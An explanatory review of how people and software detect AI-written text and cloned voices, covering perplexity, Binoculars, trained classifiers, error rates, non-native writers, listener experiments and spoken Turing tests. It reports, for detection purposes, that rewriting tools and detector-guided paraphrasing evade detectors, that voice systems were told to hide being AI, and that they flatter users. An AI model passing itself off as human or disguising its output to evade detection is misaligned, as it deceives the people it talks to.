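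Some readers have much better cues. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors...* (2025), asked people to read 300 non-fiction articles and judge whether a human or an AI wrote each one. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing misclassified only one article. They beat most of the automatic detectors in the study, even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI articles or prompted the model to write more like a human. The readers looked for words that AI often uses, and also for formality, lack of originality and too much tidy explanation.

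A majority vote makes a group look more accurate than its members. If five readers were each right 93% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, their majority vote would be wrong about once in 300 articles. Still, 93% is far above what ordinary judges have managed with text. It also shows that a person could spot the clues without software in articles of that length from early-2025 models.

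Frequent chatbot users do not always have an advantage. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at picking out GPT-5's answers, and they relied on punctuation and typing errors instead of length. But they had no advantage when asked to pick the human's answer, and none against GPT-4. Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from chatbot use in their live games. A model's habits can recur over hundreds of words in an article, but a five-minute chat has only a few short lines, and a persona suppresses the habits that regular users know. What people use chatbots for may also matter, since somebody who edits AI drafts every day sees more of their style than somebody who asks for recipes.

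Zhang and colleagues also tested 33 AI experts on the language tasks. The experts recognised more of the AI answers than other judges did, but their accuracy on human answers did not differ significantly. If they had simply been more suspicious, they would also have mislabelled more humans as AI, so this looks like a modest advantage in skill.

Judges who never learn the right answer have no way to drop a bad rule. Zhang and colleagues told some judges after each practice trial whether they had been right, then tested them without feedback. Accuracy rose slightly in the language tasks, but not significantly. Diel and colleagues' review reported more encouraging results, with an average accuracy of 65% in studies that helped participants, for example with feedback, advice from an AI system or exaggerated versions of the flaws in a fake. That average combines people who had learned to see the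 clues with people who had software to point them out.

Months of editing AI text also give people far more exposure than a short practice session. Frequent users see thousands of examples whose origin they know, and they see each new model's style as it arrives. That would explain why they do well when brief feedback helps so little, but so far the evidence is only a correlation. People who are already good at noticing style may be more likely to use language models for writing, and none of these studies randomly assigned people to use or avoid chatbots for months.

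## How AI-text detectors work and how often they err

Some AI-text detectors score a passage by how predictable its words are to a language model. Others are classifiers trained on millions of texts labelled as human or AI. On ordinary prose of a few hundred words, the best classifiers now wrongly flag fewer than 1% of human passages and catch nearly all AI ones. They do worse when an AI system has imitated a particular author, and human writing that an AI system has edited is hard to classify at all.

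### Perplexity

To score a finished passage, a detector runs a language model over it and reads off the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that the writer actually used. Perplexity (PPL) combines these probabilities into one number. For a passage of L tokens:

log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. Suppose the four tokens of a short sentence had probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.04, and the perplexity is 1 divided by the fourth root of that product, or about 2.2. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. If the writer had used less likely second and fourth tokens, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, the perplexity would be about 7.1.

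Language models mostly select likely tokens, and people choose unlikely ones more often, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. According to Emi and Spero's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), the original GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness", or how much the perplexity varies across a text.

Perplexity alone can mislead in both directions. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call one failure the "capybara problem". They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The request makes both words likely, but a detector is given only the answer, where they are a very unlikely pair, so the passage has a high perplexity and looks human. Famous human texts cause the opposite error. The Declaration of Independence appears many times in a model's training data, so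 the model can predict every word of it and the text looks like AI output.

### DetectGPT and Binoculars

DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023, compares a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. One model replaces some of the words to make perhaps 100 copies. Another computes the log probability of the original, x, and of each copy, x̃. The score is the difference:

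d = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

Machine text tends to lie near a local peak of the model's probabilities, so almost any change makes it less likely and d is large. A person's text already contains unlikely choices, so some changes make it more likely and others less, which keeps d closer to zero. The copies are about the same subject as the original, so the effect of an odd subject should largely cancel out. It did not fully cancel out for the passage about the capybara, which scored 0.14, below the threshold of 0.17, and passed as human.

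*Survey on Plagiarism Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that DetectGPT raised the best AUC among methods that need no training examples from 0.81 to 0.95. But DetectGPT works best with access to the model that wrote the text, which outsiders rarely have. Hager and colleagues tested it on pairs of chats using a small substitute model and found it no better than guessing. A later version, Fast-DetectGPT, saves time by running the language model once instead of once for every altered copy of the text.

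Binoculars deals with the capybara problem by using two closely related language models. It divides the log-perplexity of the passage under one model by a "cross-perplexity" that involves both:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL, where log X-PPL = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log qᵢ(v)

By default, q is the set of probabilities from the model that also supplies the perplexity, p is the set from its companion model, and v runs over every possible token. The top of the fraction measures how unexpected the actual tokens were. The bottom measures how unexpected they would have been, on average, if the companion model had generated each one. A strange subject raises both, so the ratio stays about the same. Binoculars labels a passage AI if the ratio is below 0.901. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, above the average for human writing, but its ratio was only 0.73, so Binoculars correctly labeled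 it AI.

In 2024 Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Newer results conflict. In *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested Binoculars on texts by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 42% of the essays, 22% of the creative writing and none of the scientific abstracts. But they work for a company that sells a competing detector, and they did not run Binoculars with its default pair of models. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT detected 91–94% of AI text, also at a false positive rate of 1%. Anyone who wants to use these free methods should therefore first test them on the kind of text they expect to receive.

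### Classifiers that learn from examples

GPTZero's developers have replaced perplexity with a neural network that learns from labelled texts, although Hager and colleagues and the research group Epoch AI still describe GPTZero as a perplexity method. The network's training set holds about 28 million documents, most of them news and web articles. For each document, the network estimates the probabilities that it is human, AI or mixed. Adam and colleagues added the mixed class because, without it, a score of 50% could mean either that half of the text is AI-written or that the detector is unsure about all of it.

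A classifier will use any differences between the human and AI texts it is trained on, including accidental ones. In one public dataset, the human scientific papers are all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI versions have normal formatting. A network trained on them could score very well by detecting the spaces, but it would then fail on a properly typeset paper. Test sets can have the same flaw. According to *Humanized but Still True?*, line breaks alone separate the human and AI texts in several scientific benchmark sets.

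Pangram's developers, Emi and Spero, use what they call mirror prompts so that their classifier can't separate human from AI text by subject or length. For every human text in the training set, they have a language model write one on the same subject and of about the same length. For a two-star restaurant review, for example, the model writes a two-star review of the same restaurant.

The number of examples matters less than how difficult they are. Emi and Spero found that accuracy stopped improving at about 40,000 examples per type of text, because most documents were easy and the network had nothing more to learn from them. They therefore used a procedure called hard negative mining:

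1. Train a first classifier on a random sample of human texts and their AI mirrors.
2. Run it on a pool of millions of other human texts and collect those that it wrongly labels AI.
3. Generate an AI mirror for each of these difficult texts.
4. Add both to the training set, train again, and repeat until the classifier stops improving.

The false positive rate on human texts that Emi and Spero had kept out of training fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, and on Wikipedia articles from 5.34% to 0.05%. However, these texts came from the same collections as the training data, so the test measures how well Pangram does on familiar kinds of writing. When they left all email out of training, the false positive rate on emails from the energy company Enron was 0.8%. After they added some of those emails, the classifier made no errors on 1,000 others. Writers are thus more likely to be falsely flagged when the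 training data lacks their kind of text.

GPTZero's developers also lower the false-positive rate after scoring by changing low-confidence verdicts of "AI" or "mixed" to "human". This protects human writers but necessarily causes the detector to miss some AI text.

### Error rates on ordinary prose

Early classifiers did badly, and OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of its low accuracy. The evidence on current ones is much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. They had four language models write a counterpart to each. The table gives the error rates with every detector's threshold at 0.5:

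| Detector | Human text flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

RoBERTa, an open-source classifier trained on the output of the 2019 model GPT-2, misses almost no AI text, but only because it flags almost all text, including human writing. Originality.ai nearly always scores AI text higher than human text, but many of its scores for AI text, especially novels, are below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 misses them. When Jabarian and Imas instead chose the best threshold for each genre, Originality.ai missed fewer than 5% of the AI passages in every genre and flagged at most about 2% of the human ones. Those are best-case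 figures, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same passages they then scored.

Pangram's 0.0% false positive rate comes from 1,992 passages, so its true rate could be as high as about 0.15%. Jabarian and Imas also compare the detectors at a maximum false positive rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, but 1,992 passages are too few to confirm a rate that low.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models and the detector versions of June 2026. It took 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote passages under two conditions. In one, they got only a short request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". In the other, they saw five passages by one of the authors and had to imitate that author's style. These are the error rates for each detector's default verdict:

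| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, flagged as AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI with a short request, missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| AI imitating a scientist, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Newer models have therefore not made detection harder by default. Asking a model to imitate someone does make it harder, especially in science, where Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations of scientists. Scientific prose may leave less room for the habits that give a model away. Imitations were easiest to catch in fiction, where detectors missed 1% to 5%, though Originality.ai also wrongly flagged 10% of the human fiction. In GPTZero's own tests, Pangram likewise did worse on abstracts, where it caught 87% of the AI texts, than on essays, where it caught 99.8%.

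Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, provide evidence from real use. They ran GPTZero and Pangram on applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applicants in 2020, 2021 and 2022 could hardly have used ChatGPT, so nearly every flag in those years is a false positive. The ranges cover the three years:

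| Detector and verdict counted | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed" with any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The false positive rate here depends more on which verdicts are counted than on which detector is used. Treating "mixed" as evidence of AI use leads to many more false suspicions than counting only "AI". The risk also grows with the number of essays, so a false positive rate of 0.3% per essay becomes about 1.5% for five. The highest rates are all from 2022, when the deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so a few of those flags may be correct. By 2025, GPTZero gave its strictest verdict to 56% of applicants, a rise too large to be due to false positives.

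Two detectors with low error rates in tests can still disagree about real texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the "AI" articles human and 10 of the "human" articles AI or mixed. Nobody knows who wrote the disputed articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was wrong. Journalists may also have edited some AI drafts, which would make both labels partly right.

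### Short texts, unfamiliar models and other languages

Short texts contain fewer clues. Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately, again with thresholds chosen to suit the sample. GPTZero missed between 1% and 13% of AI product reviews of that length, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged 3% of human ones. Pangram missed at most 1.5% of the AI reviews and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. Originality.ai gave no score for some of the passages because they were too short. Most companies recommend a minimum length. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, recommends at least 300 words.

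A detector can also fail on text from a model that was not in its training data. Emi and Spero reported in 2024 that GPTZero and Originality.ai could not reliably detect text from GPT-4, then fairly new. Both now catch nearly all text that much stronger models produce from plain prompts, presumably because their developers kept adding new examples. A model's age can matter as much as its ability. Adam and colleagues suggest that GPTZero may fail to detect text from GPT-2, and it also had difficulty with the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. Pangram did better on unfamiliar models in its developers' tests, catching more than 99.6% of texts from seven open models absent from its training data, at a false positive rate of 1%.

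Old benchmarks can miss such problems. RAID, which Liam Dugan and colleagues published in 2024, compared detectors on a large collection that included paraphrased texts and texts with altered characters. But its AI texts come from models now several generations old. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) therefore used only human texts from RAID and generated fresh AI texts with recent models. Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. With samples that small, either detector could still have a true error rate of about 1.5% on each kind of text.

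There is less evidence for languages other than English. GPTZero's developers tested three detectors on 2,200 texts in 24 languages, using each company's own threshold. GPTZero caught 97.6% of the AI texts, Pangram 94.9% and Originality.ai 97.9%. But Originality.ai's overall accuracy was 91.5%, which implies that it also flagged about 15% of the human texts, while the other two flagged almost none. Pangram and Originality.ai used different models here than they use for English, so an error rate measured in English is a poor guide to the reliability of a verdict on an essay in Hindi.

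### Rewritten, edited and mixed text

To avoid detection, people can use software that rewrites AI text to remove its typical patterns. After Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages through one such commercial tool, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Adam and colleagues got the opposite result in 2026. Of 1,000 AI texts that they had disguised in various ways, GPTZero caught 93.5% and Pangram 49.7%.

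Both results may be correct, because the tools and detector versions differed. But GPTZero's developers tested it on output from the same rewriting services they had used to train it, which gave it a clear advantage. A detector's success against one tool therefore does not carry over to the next. Rewriting does not always help text evade detection, either. *Humanized but Still True?* cites research in which plain paraphrasing made text easier for Fast-DetectGPT to flag, whereas paraphrasing guided by a detector's scores evaded even robust detectors.

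It is harder to decide how a detector should classify text that a person wrote and an AI system then polished. In the benchmark that *Humanized but Still True?* cites, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT detected only 15–31% of human texts that a language model had rewritten. GPTZero is designed to count polished human writing as a kind of AI text.

Whether a flag on such a text is an error depends on the rule the reader wants to enforce. If a university bans all use of AI, the flag is correct, but if it allows help with grammar, the same flag could implicate a student who followed the rules. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) addresses the same problem at scientific journals and conferences that let reviewers polish their reviews with AI but not generate them.

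Some detectors now try to distinguish AI-edited text from AI-written text. In its developers' test, GPTZero correctly labelled 4,175 of 4,631 AI-polished texts (90%). It labelled 247 as purely AI-written, mostly those that had been edited more heavily, and 205 as human-written. EditLens, another detector, classifies texts scoring below 0.16 as human, those from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited, and those above 0.63 as AI-generated. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that AI-written texts share measurable features of style while the effects of AI editing vary, which makes the middle of such a scale difficult to judge. Some words suggest AI editing, such as "notably", which appears 27 times as often in the AI-edited texts as in human ones. But a person can delete the word from an edited text or use it in their own writing.

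### Non-native writers

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated on average, but classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

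Low perplexity was the likely cause. Someone with a limited vocabulary uses common words in common patterns, which a language model finds predictable. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them. This is a problem for anyone relying on these detectors, because students could avoid suspicion by using AI.

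Commercial detectors have since improved on this test. Emi and Spero report that an updated GPTZero flagged 7.7% of the same TOEFL essays and that Pangram flagged none. Pangram flagged none of 3,907 essays by school students learning English, and about five of 5,600 by undergraduates in Asia. Its training pool included 165,000 texts by non-native writers, which probably explains much of the difference. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported that its detector was significantly biased against non-native writers only on texts below its 300-word minimum.

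Those figures come from companies with a product to defend, but Isley and colleagues also found no sign that GPTZero had a higher false positive rate on essays of that length by international applicants or by those who had taken an English test. Applicants to a competitive American master's programme probably write better English than most learners, however, so the finding may not hold for beginners.

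Many free detectors are still unsafe for non-native writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them at default settings on academic manuscripts that non-native authors had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT existed. The four detectors that use simple word probabilities flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts as AI-written. RoBERTa flagged 93%, Fast-DetectGPT 25% and Binoculars almost none. A rate near 100% mainly shows that the default threshold is wrong for academic prose. The study also had no comparison group of native writers, so it does not show how many of the false flags were due to non-native English.

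Park and colleagues compared each manuscript with the version that a native-speaking editor returned. After editing, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 17% to 8%. The rise is compatible with Liang and colleagues' finding that detectors flagged texts less often after ChatGPT improved the wording, because the two kinds of editing differ. An editor mainly removes mistakes, which are unlikely tokens, and so makes a text more predictable, whereas ChatGPT added rarer words, which made the text less predictable. Better English can therefore raise or lower a writer's risk of being falsely flagged, depending on what changed and which detector the reader uses.

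### Whether detection must eventually fail

Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that detection has a mathematical limit, based on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the chance that a machine text belongs to the set and the chance that a human text does. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text.

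The texts that a detector flags are one such set, and the two chances are its true and false positive rates. The true positive rate therefore cannot exceed the false positive rate by more than TV. If we draw the highest curve that this rule allows and measure the area under it, we get the bound:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector could catch more than 21% of the machine texts, however much data or computing power its developers had. If future models bring TV close to 0, detection from the text alone will be little better than guessing.

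The bound does not give the value of TV for any real model, but results from existing detectors show that it is often large. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram caught about 98% of Claude Opus 4's passages without flagging a human one. Apart from sampling error, TV between those two sources is therefore at least 0.98, and at that value the bound allows an AUC of up to 0.9998. Pangram caught only about half of Gemini's imitations of scientists, so by the same reasoning TV in that case is at least about 0.5. It could be much higher, since a better detector might catch the rest.

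TV does not have to shrink as models become more capable. Hans and colleagues note that a perfect model of human language would by definition be undetectable, but training chatbots as assistants pulls their writing away from that of ordinary people. *Humanized but Still True?* cites a finding that commercial detectors classify text from base models, which have not had this training, as human. A developer can also increase TV on purpose by adding a watermark.

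Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied to Sadasivan that even a small difference becomes detectable with enough samples. Suppose some feature appears in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones, and nothing else separates them, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2. A judge with one text will be right 60% of the time. Among 100 independent texts from the same source, about 60 should have the feature if the source is a machine, and about 40 if it is a person. A judge who calls the source a machine when the count is above 50 will be right about 98% of the time.

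The two results are compatible because Sadasivan's bound applies to a single text and Chakraborty's reply to a collection. The reply can help a review site that suspects an account with hundreds of posts, but not a teacher with one essay. Chakraborty's calculation assumes that the texts are independent, but one person's posts, like the messages in a long chat, tend to repeat the same clues.

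## Synthetic voices: listeners and detectors

Software can now clone a voice from a few short recordings and make it read out any text. People who hear a single sentence have trouble telling a good clone from a real recording. Spoken conversation has been harder for AI systems to fake, but the tests that show this used systems from 2025, and newer ones have better timing. Automatic detectors pick up much that listeners miss, though they do worse on synthesizers that were not in their training data.

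### How software copies a voice

Text-to-speech software usually works in two steps. One neural network turns the text into a description of the sound, and a second turns that description into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. The description may be a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, or a series of audio tokens, which are codes for tiny slices of sound. Some newer systems predict these tokens one after another, much as a language model predicts words.

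To clone a voice, another network reduces a recording to a speaker representation, a list of numbers that reflects the pitch, timbre and accent of the voice but not the words. The synthesizer takes this list as an extra input and generates the new sentence to match it. Two recordings of one person should produce similar lists, so researchers can also use the lists to compare voices. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used lists of 192 numbers to find the closest-sounding match for each of 220 speakers.

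Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. A person talks, and the software changes the voice but keeps the words and most of the timing.

Text-to-speech and voice conversion can both leave traces in the audio. A text-to-speech system generates the rhythm of a sentence, and the result may be too regular or lack breaths. Rebuilding a waveform from a compressed description can blur fine detail, especially at high frequencies. A real recording also carries the echo and background noise of one room, while a synthetic one may be unnaturally clean or have an echo that doesn't fit its background. A trace that is obvious in one recording may be missing from another, because voice conversion takes its rhythm from a real person and an ordinary phone line removes the high frequencies.

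Finding such a trace shows only that the voice is synthetic. Who is speaking, and whether a machine is choosing the words, are separate questions:

| Case | Is the voice synthetic? | Is it the person it seems to be? | Is a machine choosing the words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient who has lost their speech types messages for a clone of their old voice to read | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fraudster speaks through voice-conversion software | Yes | No | No |
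| An impressionist phones a radio station | No | No | No |
| An AI agent makes calls in a cloned voice | Yes | No | Yes |

A perfect detector of synthetic speech would flag a patient who speaks through a voice synthesizer but not an impressionist imitating someone else. People may find the impressionist easier to catch. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which people found fake political speeches harder to spot when a synthesizer supplied the voice than when an actor did.

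### Cloned sentences and real ones

Older experiments suggested that listeners were fairly good at recognising synthetic speech. Barrington and colleagues report that listeners in a 2023 study by Mai and colleagues were right 70% of the time, while a later paper gives the figure as 73%. But that study used only one English and one Chinese speaker, and its sentences lasted 2 to 11 seconds.

Barrington and colleagues used much better clones, made with ElevenLabs software. A January 2024 robocall had used a clone of President Biden's voice, made with the same company's software, to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The researchers cloned each of their 220 American speakers from just two recordings. They then played single clips, half of them clones, to 300 online listeners and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated.

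Listeners correctly labelled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7. They did clearly better than guessing, but not well enough for their judgment to be reliable protection. At that accuracy, someone who hung up on every caller who sounded synthetic would still talk to 39% of the clones and hang up on a third of the real people.

A separate group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs when both clips were real and came from one speaker, 83% when one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, and 11% when the clips came from two real speakers with similar voices. Listeners knew each speaker only from a clip lasting a few seconds, so the experiment did not test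 how much years of familiarity with a voice, such as a son's, would help someone recognize a clone.

Listeners most often said they had recognised AI voices by their inflection, breathing and background noise. Every listener correctly classified the same six clips, which were all real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". Five of the six were unscripted. Across all the clips, though, the amount of background noise had no significant effect on accuracy, and Barrington and colleagues advise people to ignore it.

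Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, although the unscripted clips also tended to be longer. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. This seems sensible, but their clones read out transcripts of what the real speakers had said. The advice might fail against a fraudster who talks through voice-conversion software and so supplies natural hesitations.

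In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) removed most of these clues, such as breaths, background noise and other stray sounds, from 40 human recordings and from clones of the same 40 voices. Each clone was made from about four minutes of speech. Fifty British listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human. Their average d′ was 0.10, not significantly above zero. In a second experiment the rates were 70% and 72%, with a d′ of 0.13, which was just statistically significant. A listener with that sensitivity would pick the real voice out of a pair only about 54% of the time.

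The cleaning probably explains part of the difference from Barrington and colleagues' result. If so, their listeners relied more on the sounds around the voice than on the voice itself. The longer samples may also have produced better clones. Either way, listeners are at a disadvantage, because a forger can also edit a clip and collect four minutes of speech.

Lavan and colleagues also looked for "hyperrealism", in which people judge synthetic voices human more often than real ones, as interrogators did with GPT-4.5's text. They found none overall, although some clones sounded more real than their originals. Synthetic voices that were not copies of anyone did much worse. Listeners labelled 41% of them human, against 81% of the real voices. Yet before the same listeners knew that any of the voices were synthetic, they had rated these synthetic voices slightly more trustworthy than the human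 ones, at 58 against 54 out of 100.

The real recordings labelled human 81% of the time were the same ones that listeners had labelled human only 62% of the time when the alternatives were clones. People apparently judge a voice partly against the other voices in the experiment, so a rate for real speech means little unless you know how good the fakes were.

### Growing doubts about real speech

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 listening game with newer synthesizers. Anyone could play online. Each round presented one clip, which players could replay before calling it real or fake, and they then learned the answer. The new version collected 35,532 verdicts from 1,768 players on speech from 138 text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems. The last column of the table follows from the published rates:

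| Year | Fake speech labelled fake | Real speech labelled real | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.21 |
| 2026 | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech but no worse at hearing the flaws in fakes. They are right about the suspicion, but their other conclusion doesn't follow. If players had only become more suspicious, they would also have caught more fakes, about 80% under the bell-curve model. They caught 71%, so telling real speech from fake has also become harder. The recordings could explain some of the change, since two of the three collections that supplied the real speech are newer than the 2021 game.

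Players caught 61% of the fakes from commercial services, almost exactly the rate that Barrington and colleagues found for clones. They caught 66% of the fakes from systems that predict audio tokens like a language model, and 75% of those from an older design. The average for all fakes therefore overstates how often players catch fakes from the most widely available systems.

Accuracy improved slightly with practice, from 67% in players' first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15, and soon levelled off after that. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up. Neither age nor being a native English speaker made much difference.

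Listeners did even worse in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), averaging below 50% accuracy on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. They relied on hesitations, pauses and an expressive tone, which current synthesizers can reproduce, and often mistook the human recordings for AI. With only 16 clips, a few unusually convincing fakes or stiff human readers could have pulled the average below chance.

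### Spoken Turing tests

*Human or Machine?* tested nine systems that respond to speech with speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In a studio, 28 people recorded conversations with them that typically lasted 20 to 60 seconds. Some prompts gave the system a human role, such as the speaker's mother discussing an exam grade, and included an instruction not to reveal its identity. The researchers discarded conversations in which it did.

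By September 2025, 397 people had listened to these recordings and to conversations between humans, and judged whether the second speaker was human. They judged the AI systems human between 7% and 31% of the time. For real people the rate was 87% in English and 70% in Chinese. No system came close to passing, although language models had already passed in text when given a suitable persona.

Ratings of 18 qualities show where the systems fell short. The systems were nearly as good as people at staying coherent, remembering what the other speaker had said and pronouncing words correctly. But their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they rarely breathed audibly or said "um". They also agreed and praised too much. When one speaker mentioned a five-day trip around Korea, the reply was "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!" A persona prompt can reduce the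 flattery, but it can't add intonation that a system is unable to produce.

The test also included dialogues in which text-to-speech software read both parts from a script. Listeners recognised these as artificial 64% of the time, compared with 84% for the conversational systems. The quality of the synthetic sound therefore explains only part of why listeners recognised the conversational systems.

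These listeners overheard conversations but could not take part in them. The researchers had also evened out the pauses between speakers and dropped many human conversations with interruptions, because the systems could not yet interrupt. These changes made the comparison fairer but removed clues that someone on a live call would have.

*TurnBench*, by Eskimez, Kumar and colleagues, notes that people usually leave only about 200 milliseconds between turns in a conversation, although planning a single word takes about 600. A listener must therefore start preparing an answer before the other person has finished. Earlier voice assistants could not do this. *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live*, by Uberti and Malkani, describes how the language model could start working only after a small program called a turn detector guessed that the user had finished. If the detector guessed too early,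 the assistant cut the user off, and if it guessed too late, the reply was slow.

Full-duplex models avoid this by listening and speaking at the same time. ChatGPT's voice mode has used one, GPT-Live, since July 8, 2026, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* explains that it can say "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is still talking. Developers can connect it to a phone line. *PersonaPlex* (2026) describes a full-duplex model that takes a cloned voice and an assigned role, so one system can now imitate a particular voice and the give-and-take of a call.

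In October 2026 the payments company Block previewed a full-duplex model trained only on recorded human conversation. In the recordings on Block's *Dessa* page, the model laughs mid-sentence and supplies a film title that the other speaker can't remember. In *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, Croucher (2026) argues that callers used to know at once from a robotic voice that they were not talking to a person, and that such models remove this warning. Croucher may well be right, but Block picked the demonstrations by hand, as Croucher notes, so they don't show how often the model would fool a caller.

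Benchmarks suggest that timing can still reveal that some voices are synthetic. *TASTE2* (2026) tests four skills: waiting while the user pauses, giving short signs of attention, taking over promptly when the user finishes, and stopping when the user interrupts. Some of the systems it compares reacted quickly to an interruption but then produced nothing useful, while others stayed coherent but reacted slowly. *HiThink Turn* (2026) reports an average delay of 0.625 seconds for its system, about three times the usual human gap.

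A short delay on a phone call is weak evidence that the speaker is a machine, because the network can cause one and people also hesitate. A pause in the middle of a sentence may be a better test. In *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026), adding telephone conversations to the training data made a model faster to answer but worse at waiting through the user's pauses. A suspicious caller could stop halfway through a thought to see whether the other party starts talking, then interrupt a long answer to see whether the reply makes sense. Long calls may reveal another fault, since Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* reports that some models sound like different people over the course of a conversation. But callers may not notice the faults that these benchmarks measure with software.

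### How audio detectors work

Older detectors cut a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measure the energy at each frequency. A classifier then learns which patterns distinguish real from synthetic speech. This works well if the synthesizer produces consistent patterns, but the classifier may learn the patterns of only a few synthesizers and fail to detect speech from others.

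Newer detectors usually start with a self-supervised speech model, trained on many hours of unlabelled recordings to fill in hidden stretches of sound. It turns each slice of a recording into a list of numbers that reflects what it learned about ordinary speech. A second network looks for inconsistencies across time and frequency and combines them into one score, which the user compares with a threshold, as with a text detector.

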